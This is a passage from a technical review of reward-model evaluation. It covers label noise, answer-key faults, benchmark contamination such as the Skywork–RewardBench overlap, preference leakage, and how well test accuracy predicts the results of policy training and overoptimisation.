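$$z=\frac{s-\mathrm{median}(s)}{1.483\times \mathrm{median}\big(|s-\mathrm{median}(s)|\big)},$$

and they remove any system whose $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Suppose seven generators win 66%, 61%, 57%, 54%, 51%, 47% and 14% of their comparisons. The median is 54%, and the median distance from it is 7 points. The weakest generator has a $z$ of −40/10.4, or about −3.9, so the rule removes it. The strongest has a $z$ of 1.2 and stays.

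The rule uses only human ratings. If it also used the metric's scores, it might remove the systems with the least accurate metric scores, which are important evidence against the metric. Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. For Gujarati to English, removing one system raised YiSi-2's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the result without outliers.

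Mathur and colleagues were also sceptical that metrics fail on good systems in particular. When they calculated correlations for groups of four systems of similar quality, the results varied widely at every quality level. For German to English, the correlation between BLEU's ranking and the human one was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. They suggest that systems this close may differ in their human ratings only by chance.

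Both points apply to the generator rankings that Frick and colleagues derived from reward models' scores. Some of those rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.95 or above, but the 20 generators ranged from GPT-4o down to Llama 3 8B. Recalculating the correlations for only the best ten would test whether the agreement depended on the weak generators, but with so few generators, a low correlation would be hard to interpret.

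### Close pairs have noisier labels

If a test set keeps only pairs from equally strong generators, or takes both responses from one model, knowing which model wrote a response doesn't help identify the better one. In the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations, where each pair comes from a single model, the best mean score was 69%.

For preference labels, however, close pairs are also harder for people to judge. Llama 2's reward model did much worse on pairs that annotators found close, and part of that decline came from the labels. Li and colleagues trained three versions of a video generator with different reward models, then had people compare the results on 80 prompts in three separate rounds. For one pair of versions, two rounds agreed on 63.3% of the prompts, compared with only 55.8% for the pair closest in quality.

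If errors are independent, these agreement rates imply that 24% and 33% of single labels are wrong. A reward model with a true lead of five points over another would then show an average lead of 2.6 points on the labels with less noise and 1.7 points on the others. Detecting the smaller lead takes about 2.3 times as many pairs. (With only 80 prompts, the difference between the two agreement rates could itself be chance.)

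The raters' disagreement probably reflects differences in taste rather than just carelessness, because their choices within a round were consistent. Only 5 of 240 cases formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Random choices among three videos would form a cycle 25% of the time.

Label noise could explain part of the gap in the example at the start of this section, where a reward model scored 90% on mismatched pairs and 65% on even ones. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong on the mismatched pairs and 20% on the even ones. Correcting for this noise gives true accuracies of 94% and 75%, so the reward model still does worse on even pairs, but by 19 points instead of 25. Collecting several labels for each pair in a sample of both kinds would show how much to correct.

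Label noise may depend on whether two models are related, as well as on how close they are in strength. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry strengths predict. If this factor multiplies the logarithm of the odds, a predicted win rate of 60% becomes about 64%. Voters comparing near-copies presumably concentrate on the few details that differ. Pairs from related models may therefore have less noisy labels than their similar strengths suggest. But more lopsided results also raise the identity baseline, so a builder should calculate this baseline even for a test made only from closely related models.

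### Balancing the winners

Yang and colleagues recommend keeping cross-model pairs but balancing the winners, so that any two generators win equally many of the pairs between them. Knowing which generator wrote each response then doesn't help predict which response wins, and the builder can still compare different generators.

Balancing discards many pairs when the generators are far apart in strength. In the earlier example, a test of 1,000 pairs has 600 mismatched ones, of which the stronger generator wins 540 and the weaker one 60. Balancing keeps all 60 of the weaker generator's wins and 60 of the stronger one's, and discards the other 480.

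Balancing the pairs also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 5% of the labels on mismatched pairs are wrong, whichever response is better. For the stronger generator to win 90% of the labels, its response must actually be better in about 94.4% of the pairs. In about 28 of the 60 upsets, then, the stronger generator's response was better and the rater made a mistake. That is an error rate of nearly half, compared with about 0.3% for the pairs that the stronger generator won. Across the 120 balanced pairs, the error rate is about 24%, almost five times the original 5%.

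Getting a second opinion on each of the 60 upsets would take little work and remove many of these errors. The builder should also recheck some of the expected wins, because relabelling only the upsets would favour reward models that prefer the stronger generator.

### Hard prompts and faulty answer keys

When labels come from correctness checks, comparing responses of similar quality doesn't make the labels noisier, because each response is marked separately against an answer key. The usual way to make such a test harder is to keep only prompts that a strong generator sometimes gets wrong. But a generator can also appear to fail because the prompt or its answer key is faulty, so this filter keeps a larger share of faulty prompts than of sound ones.

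Take 1,000 prompts, of which 20, or 2%, are faulty. A generator with 95% accuracy answers each sound prompt 32 times, and the builder applies the 10% to 90% rule. Only about 7% of the sound prompts pass, or 73 of 980. Suppose half of the faulty ones pass. The filtered test has 83 prompts, and 10 of them, about 12%, are faulty. The share of faulty prompts after filtering is

$$q'=\frac{q\,s_f}{q\,s_f+(1-q)\,s_g},$$

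where $q$ is the share before filtering, $s_f$ is the fraction of faulty prompts that pass and $s_g$ is the fraction of sound ones that pass. The result depends heavily on the generator:

| Generator's accuracy on each sound prompt | Sound prompts left | Faulty prompts left | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 889 | 10 | 1% |
| 90% | 392 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 95% | 73 | 10 | 12% |
| 98% | 4 | 10 | 73% |

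If a prompt's stored answer is simply wrong, a strong generator will almost never match it, so the 10% minimum removes the prompt. Ambiguous questions are more likely to survive, because the generator may sometimes follow the reading behind the stored answer and sometimes another that is equally valid. A filter that requires some wrong answers but no minimum number of right ones would keep nearly all the faulty prompts of both kinds. In the example with 95% accuracy, their share would be about 22%.

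The effect on scores also depends on the type of fault. If 12% of the prompts are ambiguous and both responses in each of their pairs are correct, a perfect reward model has an expected score of 94%. If the stored answers to those prompts are wrong instead, and each pair contains one correct response and one that repeats the mistake, the perfect model scores 88%, and a reward model that makes the same mistake can score higher.

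A builder should therefore check the answer keys after filtering, when few prompts remain. At ten minutes each, checking all 83 would take about 14 hours, compared with 167 for the original 1,000. The builder should start with prompts where several strong generators give the same answer and it differs from the key. Someone still has to work through these problems, because strong models can make the same mistake.

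Excluding weak generators entirely also means the pool covers less of what a policy might write. A builder can instead keep them and report accuracy separately for mismatched and close pairs, with the identity baseline beside each score.

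## Contamination and how long a test set stays new

A test set is new only to reward models that have not been trained on it. Once the builder publishes the pairs, any later reward model may have been trained on them. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, notes that researchers can sometimes detect such contamination afterwards but can't undo it, and that the risk grows as a benchmark ages.

### Four routes into a reward model

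The test's prompts can appear in the training data with other responses. The test's responses can appear there too, perhaps with their gold labels. Even if no test pair leaks, the training data may contain many other responses from the same generators, and the reward model then learns patterns typical of their responses. A developer who never trains on the test can still build many reward models and keep the one that scores highest on it.

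Sampling new responses makes any memory of the old ones useless. If the new responses come from unseen generators, the reward model won't have learned those generators' typical patterns either. But it may still have seen the prompts, and how much this matters depends on the prompt. If a mathematics problem has one answer and the reward model has memorised it, any new response with a different answer is easy to reject. Having seen a prompt for a poem is little help in predicting which of two new poems people will prefer. The correctness half of PPE is vulnerable to memorised answers because Frick and colleagues took its questions from older public benchmarks.

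New pairs also remove the luck from the score of a model that was selected for scoring well. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good variants and tests them all on the same 1,000 pairs. If every two variants disagree on 10% of the pairs, the best of the 20 will score about 1.3 percentage points above their average by chance. This advantage disappears on new pairs, but it returns once developers start selecting by the new score. Selection can also favour methods that suit one kind of test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark design, compares this to using the same validation set repeatedly. New pairs of the same kind wouldn't remove the advantage those methods have.

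### The Skywork overlap

In the best-documented case, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 public preference pairs. The larger one took first place on RewardBench, then the standard public test of reward models. Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, later found that many of the training prompts overlapped with the test's, and he describes the search in an online note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

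His script reports a match if two prompts share a run of at least seven words. It found matches for 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, and 530 of these were mathematics or programming problems. Some matches may only be common phrases, but others were clearly the same prompt.

Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset that nobody had copied from RewardBench. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the dataset's user requests itself, starting from an empty chat template. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of RewardBench's prompts and that the model reproduced them from memory. Some of RewardBench's prompts had also come from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

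Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and released a second version of their data. They also ran Lambert's script on two other widely used preference datasets.

| Dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, second version | 445 | 460 |

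The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but two thirds of the affected test prompts still had a match in the data. Liu and colleagues think the remaining matches are probably harmless. The scores hardly changed when they removed those matches as well.

More surprisingly, the cleaned data gave slightly higher RewardBench scores. The smaller reward model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger model's from 93.8% to 94.3%. The larger model's score rose by two points on the reasoning questions, where most of the matches were. On *RewardBench 2*, which has mostly different prompts, its score fell from 75.8% to 75.3%. All of these changes are small enough to be mostly chance.

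So the overlap probably didn't inflate the scores. The Magpie pairs had responses from Llama and labels from ArmoRM, another reward model, so training on them didn't reveal which of RewardBench's own responses was preferred. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that differ from RewardBench's, though they did not examine the pairs closely enough to be sure.

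### When the answers leak as well

Leaked answers can have a much larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a language model trained on 10,000 ordinary samples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary samples. That model solves problems, and a reward model might gain more or less.

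A reward model can also inherit leaked test questions and answers from its base model, even if its own preference data contain none. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that some public base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers from a set of 20 benchmarks. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

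One precaution is to compare a benchmark's release date with the model's. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. This works if the questions are as recent as the benchmark, but the correctness half of PPE, released in 2024, uses older questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) likewise warns that recent publication alone doesn't make a test set clean.

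Searching the training data is more direct, but matching runs of words misses paraphrases and translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a broader search. The developers compared texts by wording and meaning, then had a language model judge whether similar texts were contamination. They removed 20,671 samples, only about 0.09% of the data, but these matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks they checked. The same search would work on preference data, provided the developer runs it or lets others see the data.

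### Arena votes in both training and testing

PPE's other half uses votes from Chatbot Arena, whose operators have also published large sets of votes that anyone can train on. If a reward model has trained on a share $c$ of the test pairs and reproduces the votes on those pairs with accuracy $m$, its expected score rises from $A$ to

$$A'=(1-c)A+cm.$$

With $A$ = 68.6%, the best score in 2024, and $m$ = 95%, a leak of 7.6% of the pairs would add two points. There is no evidence that such a leak happened, and a reward model that sees each pair once or twice may memorize far fewer votes. A model that memorized votes would also reproduce the wrong ones, so its score could exceed the noise ceiling.

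*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a dataset of 40 million preference pairs collected from more than 40 public sources. Its developers have not released the dataset, so outsiders can't check it for overlap with PPE.

Even if every shared pair were removed, the training data and PPE would still come from the same site, much the same voters and often the same generators. For a reward model trained on arena votes, such as the one that scored 69.4%, PPE is close to an ordinary held-out slice of the training data. The model's score measures how well it predicts arena votes, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model judges responses from elsewhere than the same score would be for a reward model trained on other data. A fairer test would use only votes on generators released after the training votes were cast, with any repeated prompts removed.

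### Fitting to a public score

Liu and colleagues give an example of the selection problem. After releasing their first models, they filtered the data further with several language models and raised the larger reward model's RewardBench score to 96.8%. They did not release this version, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gain came from overfitting or from better rewards.

Developers also reuse training data that has already produced high scores. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Among 31 leading open reward models, an increase in RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% came with no consistent improvement on newer tests.

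*RewardBench 2* suggests that such fitting may have occurred, because scores on the two versions were less closely correlated for outside models than for the paper's own models. But the correlation could also be weaker without any fitting if the outside models' scores covered a narrower range. The outside models were chosen from the leading ones, while the paper's own models included experiments with varied data and settings.

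In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang tried to detect fitting by changing an irrelevant detail. He used 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, another public test. The prompts tell the generator to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, leaving the answer stated once.

| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | Original | Without repeated letters | Drop |
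|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation, Llama, extra 14 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Second generation, Llama | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Second generation, Qwen3 | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First generation, Llama, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The model with the extra training data went from clearly best to second. Wang takes this as evidence that the model had overfitted to these questions, but not as proof that it was trained on the test. The evidence is modest, because the model's score dropped by only about 14 questions more than its closest sibling's. The extra data might also have included other questions with the same unusual instruction.

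### The precautions in RewardBench 2

Most of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* were unreleased, but the safety prompts came from an existing dataset, CoCoNot. The builders also compared the prompts with twenty benchmarks for finished language models and made sure none overlapped.

This comparison matters because developers want a reward model's test score to predict how well the policy will do on such benchmarks. If the test and the benchmarks shared questions, the scores could agree just because the reward model had seen those questions. The comparison doesn't rule out that the prompts appear in some reward model's training data. Using unreleased queries made this unlikely at first, but that protection ended when the builders released the test.

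Other builders rely on developers' usual practice of leaving validation data out of training. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), for example, makes its test from the validation splits of existing datasets. This takes no extra effort but depends on every developer following that practice.

### Labels from a related model

A test can favour some reward models even if they have never seen its prompts or responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 decided some of the labels in RewardBench's hard chat questions, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

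In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues measured a similar effect in language models. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models judged the students' responses to new prompts.

The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as the judge. Let $W_{ij}$ be student $i$'s win rate according to judge $j$, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. For two students $i$ and $j$, the score is

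$$L=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right).$$

With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral-7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6%. If the two judges are equally biased, each prefers its own student in about 62% of comparisons. However, GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage between them.

Leakage was larger when the teacher and judge were more closely related. It was about as strong when the teacher had been trained on the judge's answers (19.3% to 22.3%), but fell to 8.9% when the two came from the same series and to 2.8% when they came from different series in one family. Among question types, leakage was smallest on those with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

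In another experiment, the teachers only chose between pairs of responses and the students learned from those choices, which resembles reward model training. The leakage score was only 5.2%. But that score was based on the students' writing, while a reward model test measures agreement with the labels. A reward model trained to imitate a judge may therefore gain more from being tested on that judge's labels.

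New responses don't prevent contamination if the judge that labels them also labelled a reward model's training data. For example, Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM for the gold labels in their tests with new generators. ArmoRM also labelled about 73% of the first Skywork dataset, so a reward model trained on that dataset would have an advantage on those tests. To avoid this, a builder can use human labels, correctness checks or a judge unrelated to the reward models under test.

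### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Comparison with older scores | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set | The builder has to run every reward model | Possible as long as the set stays secret | The total score, which developers can still select by |
| Scheduled refresh | New prompts, responses and labels each time | Possible if the builder reruns older models | Every edition that the builder has published |
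| New arena votes | Cleaning and balancing the data | Difficult, because prompts, generators and voters all change | The kinds of response that voters favour |
| New responses to old prompts | Little, if a program marks them | Partial, because new generators change the difficulty | The prompts and the answer key |

*M-GATE* keeps its test set private and publishes only sample questions and a leaderboard. A reward model test could do the same, but then outsiders could not check the labels for errors. The builder would also need the reward model's weights, because sending the prompts to a developer's server would reveal the prompts to that developer.

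A scheduled refresh keeps more of the test open. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in obscure programming languages, plans to add at least 40 new private problems every six months and rerun every model on its leaderboard. It won't publish results for individual private problems, so that developers can't tune their models to those problems. Rerunning takes little compute for most reward models, which only score each response once. New labels are the larger expense. At four minutes a pair and $85 an hour, 1,000 new pairs with one label each would cost about $5,700.

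Without such reruns, each new edition starts a separate series of scores. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) objects to refreshed benchmarks for this reason, and adds that developers soon absorb each published edition into training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that a reworded version of RewardBench has the same limit because it is also static once published.

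Frick and colleagues could collect arena votes again, but no updated edition of PPE seems to have appeared. No other public reward model test seems to have replaced its pairs while keeping its procedure, either. *RewardBench 2* succeeded RewardBench, but it changed the format and subjects as well as the test items.

Old tests stay in use partly because many models have scores on them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) still call the first RewardBench the standard benchmark in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They used its scores to choose models for close study, and 24 of the 27 models they evaluated had a published score on it.

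A refreshed test could also help measure contamination. Reward models that predate the old edition can't have trained on its published pairs, so their change in score shows how much harder the new edition is. Suppose such a model falls from 80% to 77%, while a recent one falls from 85% to 78%. Three points of the recent model's drop are probably due to harder pairs, and the other four may come from contamination or selection. If each edition has 1,000 pairs and the two models disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of that four-point difference is about 1.4 points.

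## Whether accuracy on new pairs predicts the results of training

Developers test reward models to avoid having to train a policy with each one. Running *RewardBench 2* on a reward model with eight billion parameters takes about eight minutes, while each reinforcement learning run in the same paper took two days on 16 GPUs. The test is a useful substitute only if the reward model that scores higher also produces the better policy.

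Researchers check whether accuracy on new pairs predicts the results of training by training the same starting model against several reward models, then comparing the resulting policies' performance with the reward models' test scores. Some measure the policies' performance with human votes or standard benchmarks. Others save money by using another reward model's scores as the ground truth.

### A reward model in place of the truth

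Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied how RLHF misleads raters.) Each model served in turn as the gold reward, which was treated as the truth, while the other nine served as imperfect imitations of it, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, the researchers measured how often the imitation agreed with the gold reward on pairs of responses, and how well the policy produced with the imitation scored under the gold reward.

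They define a policy's regret as the distance between its result and the best possible one. If $J(\pi)$ is the average gold reward of policy $\pi$'s responses, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi')},$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over all policies that stay within a fixed distance of the starting model. A regret of 0 is the best possible result and 1 is the worst. Nobody can find the best possible policy, so the researchers computed a simpler ratio instead:

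$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the policy trained against the imitation, and $\pi^*$ is a policy trained the same way against the gold reward. Suppose the starting model's responses average 1.0, training on the gold reward raises this to 3.0, and training on the imitation raises it to 2.2. Training on the imitation then achieves 1.2 points of the possible 2.0-point gain, or 60%.

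The correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, which the researchers ran without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A straight-line fit on accuracy would therefore explain 57% of the variation in outcomes for best-of-N and 41% for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems a little harsh, but reward models with similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality.

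The experiment also had two advantages that a real test would lack. The same gold reward labelled the test pairs and judged the policies, so there was no disagreement between raters, and the test used the same prompts as the training outcome. The ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in their flipped labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about choosing between reward models from different developers.

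### Which pairs predict best

Sampling test responses from the policy itself gave no consistent benefit in experiments by Wen and colleagues, who built separate test sets from the responses of four models, including the Llama 3 8B policy. For PPO, the policy's own responses gave the highest correlation, 0.65, but the others ranged from 0.53 to 0.60, with uncertainties of about 0.04 each. For best-of-N, the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation, 0.64, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for the others. The original RewardBench responses, which came from many models, reached 0.75.

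The quality of the responses mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward and took the better and worse response in each test pair from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted the results of best-of-N, while accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling response best predicted those of PPO. The researchers suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so most of the responses the reward model compares are already good. This supports leaving out very weak generators when the test is meant for a reinforcement learning run.

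Accuracy can also predict the outcome less well when the test pairs use a different kind of prompt. With best-of-N, the outcome on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, code or safety pairs. With PPO, accuracy on mathematics pairs barely predicted the mathematics outcome (0.15), perhaps because PPO trains on all the prompts together and what the policy learns from one kind affects how it responds to the others.

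Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the total number of responses was fixed, using fewer prompts with more responses each generally predicted outcomes better, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the researchers fixed the number of comparisons and simulated imperfect annotators, the extra responses still helped for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, and made no clear difference for PPO. The advice to collect more responses is therefore strongest when a program can grade them with almost no effort.

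Expected calibration error, the main measure in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, correlated only weakly with the outcome here, at 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. But these reward models had learned only to rank responses, while the reward in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* is meant to be a probability.

### Overoptimisation

A policy overoptimises a reward model when further training keeps raising the reward model's scores but the true quality of the responses levels off or falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with their summaries. A test score that predicts the results of training well should give some warning of overoptimisation.

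Wen and colleagues first worked out what to expect if the reward model's score is just the gold reward plus random noise. Let $d$ be the share of the variance in the scores that comes from the gold reward. If a response scores one point above average, its gold reward is then $d$ points above average, so $d$ is the part of any apparent gain that is real. The researchers computed the relationship between $d$ and pairwise accuracy $a$ numerically, but with normally distributed rewards and noise it also has a simple form:

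$$a=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt d,\qquad d=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

At 65% accuracy, only 21% of an apparent gain is real. At 75% it is half, and at 90% it is 90%.

Under this model, the true quality never falls, because stronger selection still brings some real improvement. Some combinations in the best-of-N experiments behaved this way. With a different reward model as the truth, the gold reward declined under strong selection for nearly every imitation, although the accuracies were similar. The errors in those cases must have been concentrated in responses that the imitations scored very highly, so they can't have been random noise. Average accuracy doesn't show where errors are concentrated.

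Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured the problem directly. They used 500 mathematics problems, so an answer key could supply the truth, and 14 public reward models. A policy wrote 1,024 answers to each problem. Each reward model then picked its favourite from larger and larger samples of these. The researchers fitted one curve, $f$, to the true reward of the chosen answers and another, $g$, to the reward model's own scores for them. Both are functions of $x$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the output from the original policy. They define the degree of overoptimisation as

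$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $k$ marks the strongest selection they tried. If the two curves coincide, $\gamma$ is 0. If the area between them is 40% of the area under the true curve, $\gamma$ is 0.4.

Reward models with less overoptimisation also gave better results with best-of-64 and PPO. But finding $\gamma$ for one reward model requires scoring more than 500,000 responses. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 designs for a smaller test to see which produced scores that tracked $\gamma$ most closely. The table gives $r^2$, the squared correlation with $\gamma$, for some of these designs with each of the two policies used.

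| Right responses | Wrong responses | Scoring | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 before RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Gemma 2 27B | One pair | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One random model | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Right one must beat all | 0.94 | 0.80 |
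| Three from random models | Three from random models | Every right one must beat every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average over nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

For mathematics, the original RewardBench used the design that pairs human solutions with GPT-4's, and the resulting scores were almost unrelated to overoptimisation. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could separate right from wrong by length or style. Kim and colleagues recommend pairs that differ as little as possible except in correctness, several comparisons per prompt, and responses from many models.

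Their advice to use many models seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that the generator makes little difference, but the two experiments paired responses differently. Wen and colleagues took both responses in a pair from the same model, so recognising the model didn't help to identify the right one. In Kim and colleagues' tests with a single source of wrong responses, GPT-4o wrote every right response and another model, such as Gemma, wrote every wrong one. A reward model could score well just by preferring GPT-4o's style, which is an extreme case of the generator-identity problem. Drawing the wrong responses from random models weakens this cue, and drawing both kinds from random models should remove most of it. The number of generators may therefore matter less than whether the label can be predicted from the generator.

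Kim and colleagues found that, across the 16 designs, tests that tracked $\gamma$, their target, more closely usually predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. The best predictor of PPO results had an $r^2$ above 0.83 with those results, while one of the designs that tracked $\gamma$ most closely, with an $r^2$ near 0.9, had an $r^2$ of only 0.74 with PPO results. They think strict scoring is part of the reason. If every right response must beat every wrong one, a reward model that orders eight of nine pairs correctly gets no credit, but a policy trained with PPO could still learn a good deal from its scores. They recommend using $\gamma$ as a check on a test's design and not as the goal.

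With at most 14 reward models, the difference between 0.83 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose the recommended design using the same reward models they used to evaluate it. They tried the design on code and safety with nine reward models, and it predicted best-of-16 results better than the public tests RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, the rank correlation was just over 0.6, but with nine models it would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

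### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran the most realistic trial, because people judged the finished policies. They had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all the responses. For each reward model, they paired the response it scored highest for each prompt with another of the 16, then trained a copy of Llama on those pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Everything except the reward model stayed the same.

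They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes.

| Reward model | Score on the correctness half of PPE | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
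| None (Llama 3.1 8B unmodified) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each arena score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points. The top policy leads the bottom one by 44 points, which means it would win about 56% of battles between them. Four of the nine reward models, all popular and high-scoring on RewardBench, produced policies that voters liked no better than the starting model.

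Accuracy on PPE's arena votes was the best predictor of these scores, and Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77. With nine reward models, that figure is very uncertain. The usual method for putting an interval around a correlation $r$ from $n$ cases first transforms it:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}=1.02,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}=0.41.$$

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and transforming back gives a range of 0.22 to 0.95, so the test could predict the results of training very well or poorly.

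Even this range is probably too generous. The researchers examined more than 70 combinations of metric and subject, and with nine models, about one useless metric in forty would correlate above 0.67 by chance. The nine reward models also include three pairs that each share a developer, so they aren't fully independent.

A single reward model can also have a large influence on the correlation. The correctness scores in the table have a correlation of about 0.60 with the arena scores. Without Athene-RM-70B, which scores highest on both, the correlation falls to about 0.33.

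The trial also gave PPE's human-preference half an advantage, because most of the training prompts came from the same collection of arena battles as the test, and arena voters judged the policies. The prediction is likely to be weaker for a policy meant for legal research or programming. When the researchers adjusted the arena scores for style, the correlation with the human-preference half fell slightly, while the correctness half predicted as well as before.

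Some of the detailed results agree with the controlled experiments. On the correctness half, a measure that compares all 32 responses to a prompt predicted the outcome better than accuracy on five pairs did. Mathematics was the most predictive subject. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average result, with correlations up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

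How well a reward model ranked the 20 generators had almost no correlation with the results of training. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked them almost exactly as people did, but the policy trained with it finished near the bottom. DPO here required picking the best of 16 responses from one model, and being able to tell GPT-4o's responses from Llama 3 8B's helps little with that.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the arena scores. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the models' scores differed little, and developers may have tuned some of them to that test. The RewardBench score was no longer useful for choosing among such models, but the negative correlation does not mean that a better score makes a reward model worse.

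### When best-of-N and reinforcement learning disagree

*RewardBench 2* tested its predictions on far more reward models. For best-of-N, its builders sampled 16 answers per question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had not yet had preference training, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The questions came from seven exams covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' average scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with their exam results. The same calculation gives an interval of about 0.82 to 0.91, though many of these reward models were close variants that the builders had trained themselves.

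The correlation of 0.87 depends on the choice of generator. The builders rejected some stronger generators as too accurate, and with those the exam results did not correlate even with one another. The correlation found for a fairly weak policy may therefore not hold for a strong one.

For reinforcement learning, the builders used PPO to train the same Tulu model against 17 reward models, with the runs grouped in the table. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on the exams used to judge the PPO results, a different set from the one used for best-of-N.

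| Reward model's origin and training | Runs | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu, deliberately trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
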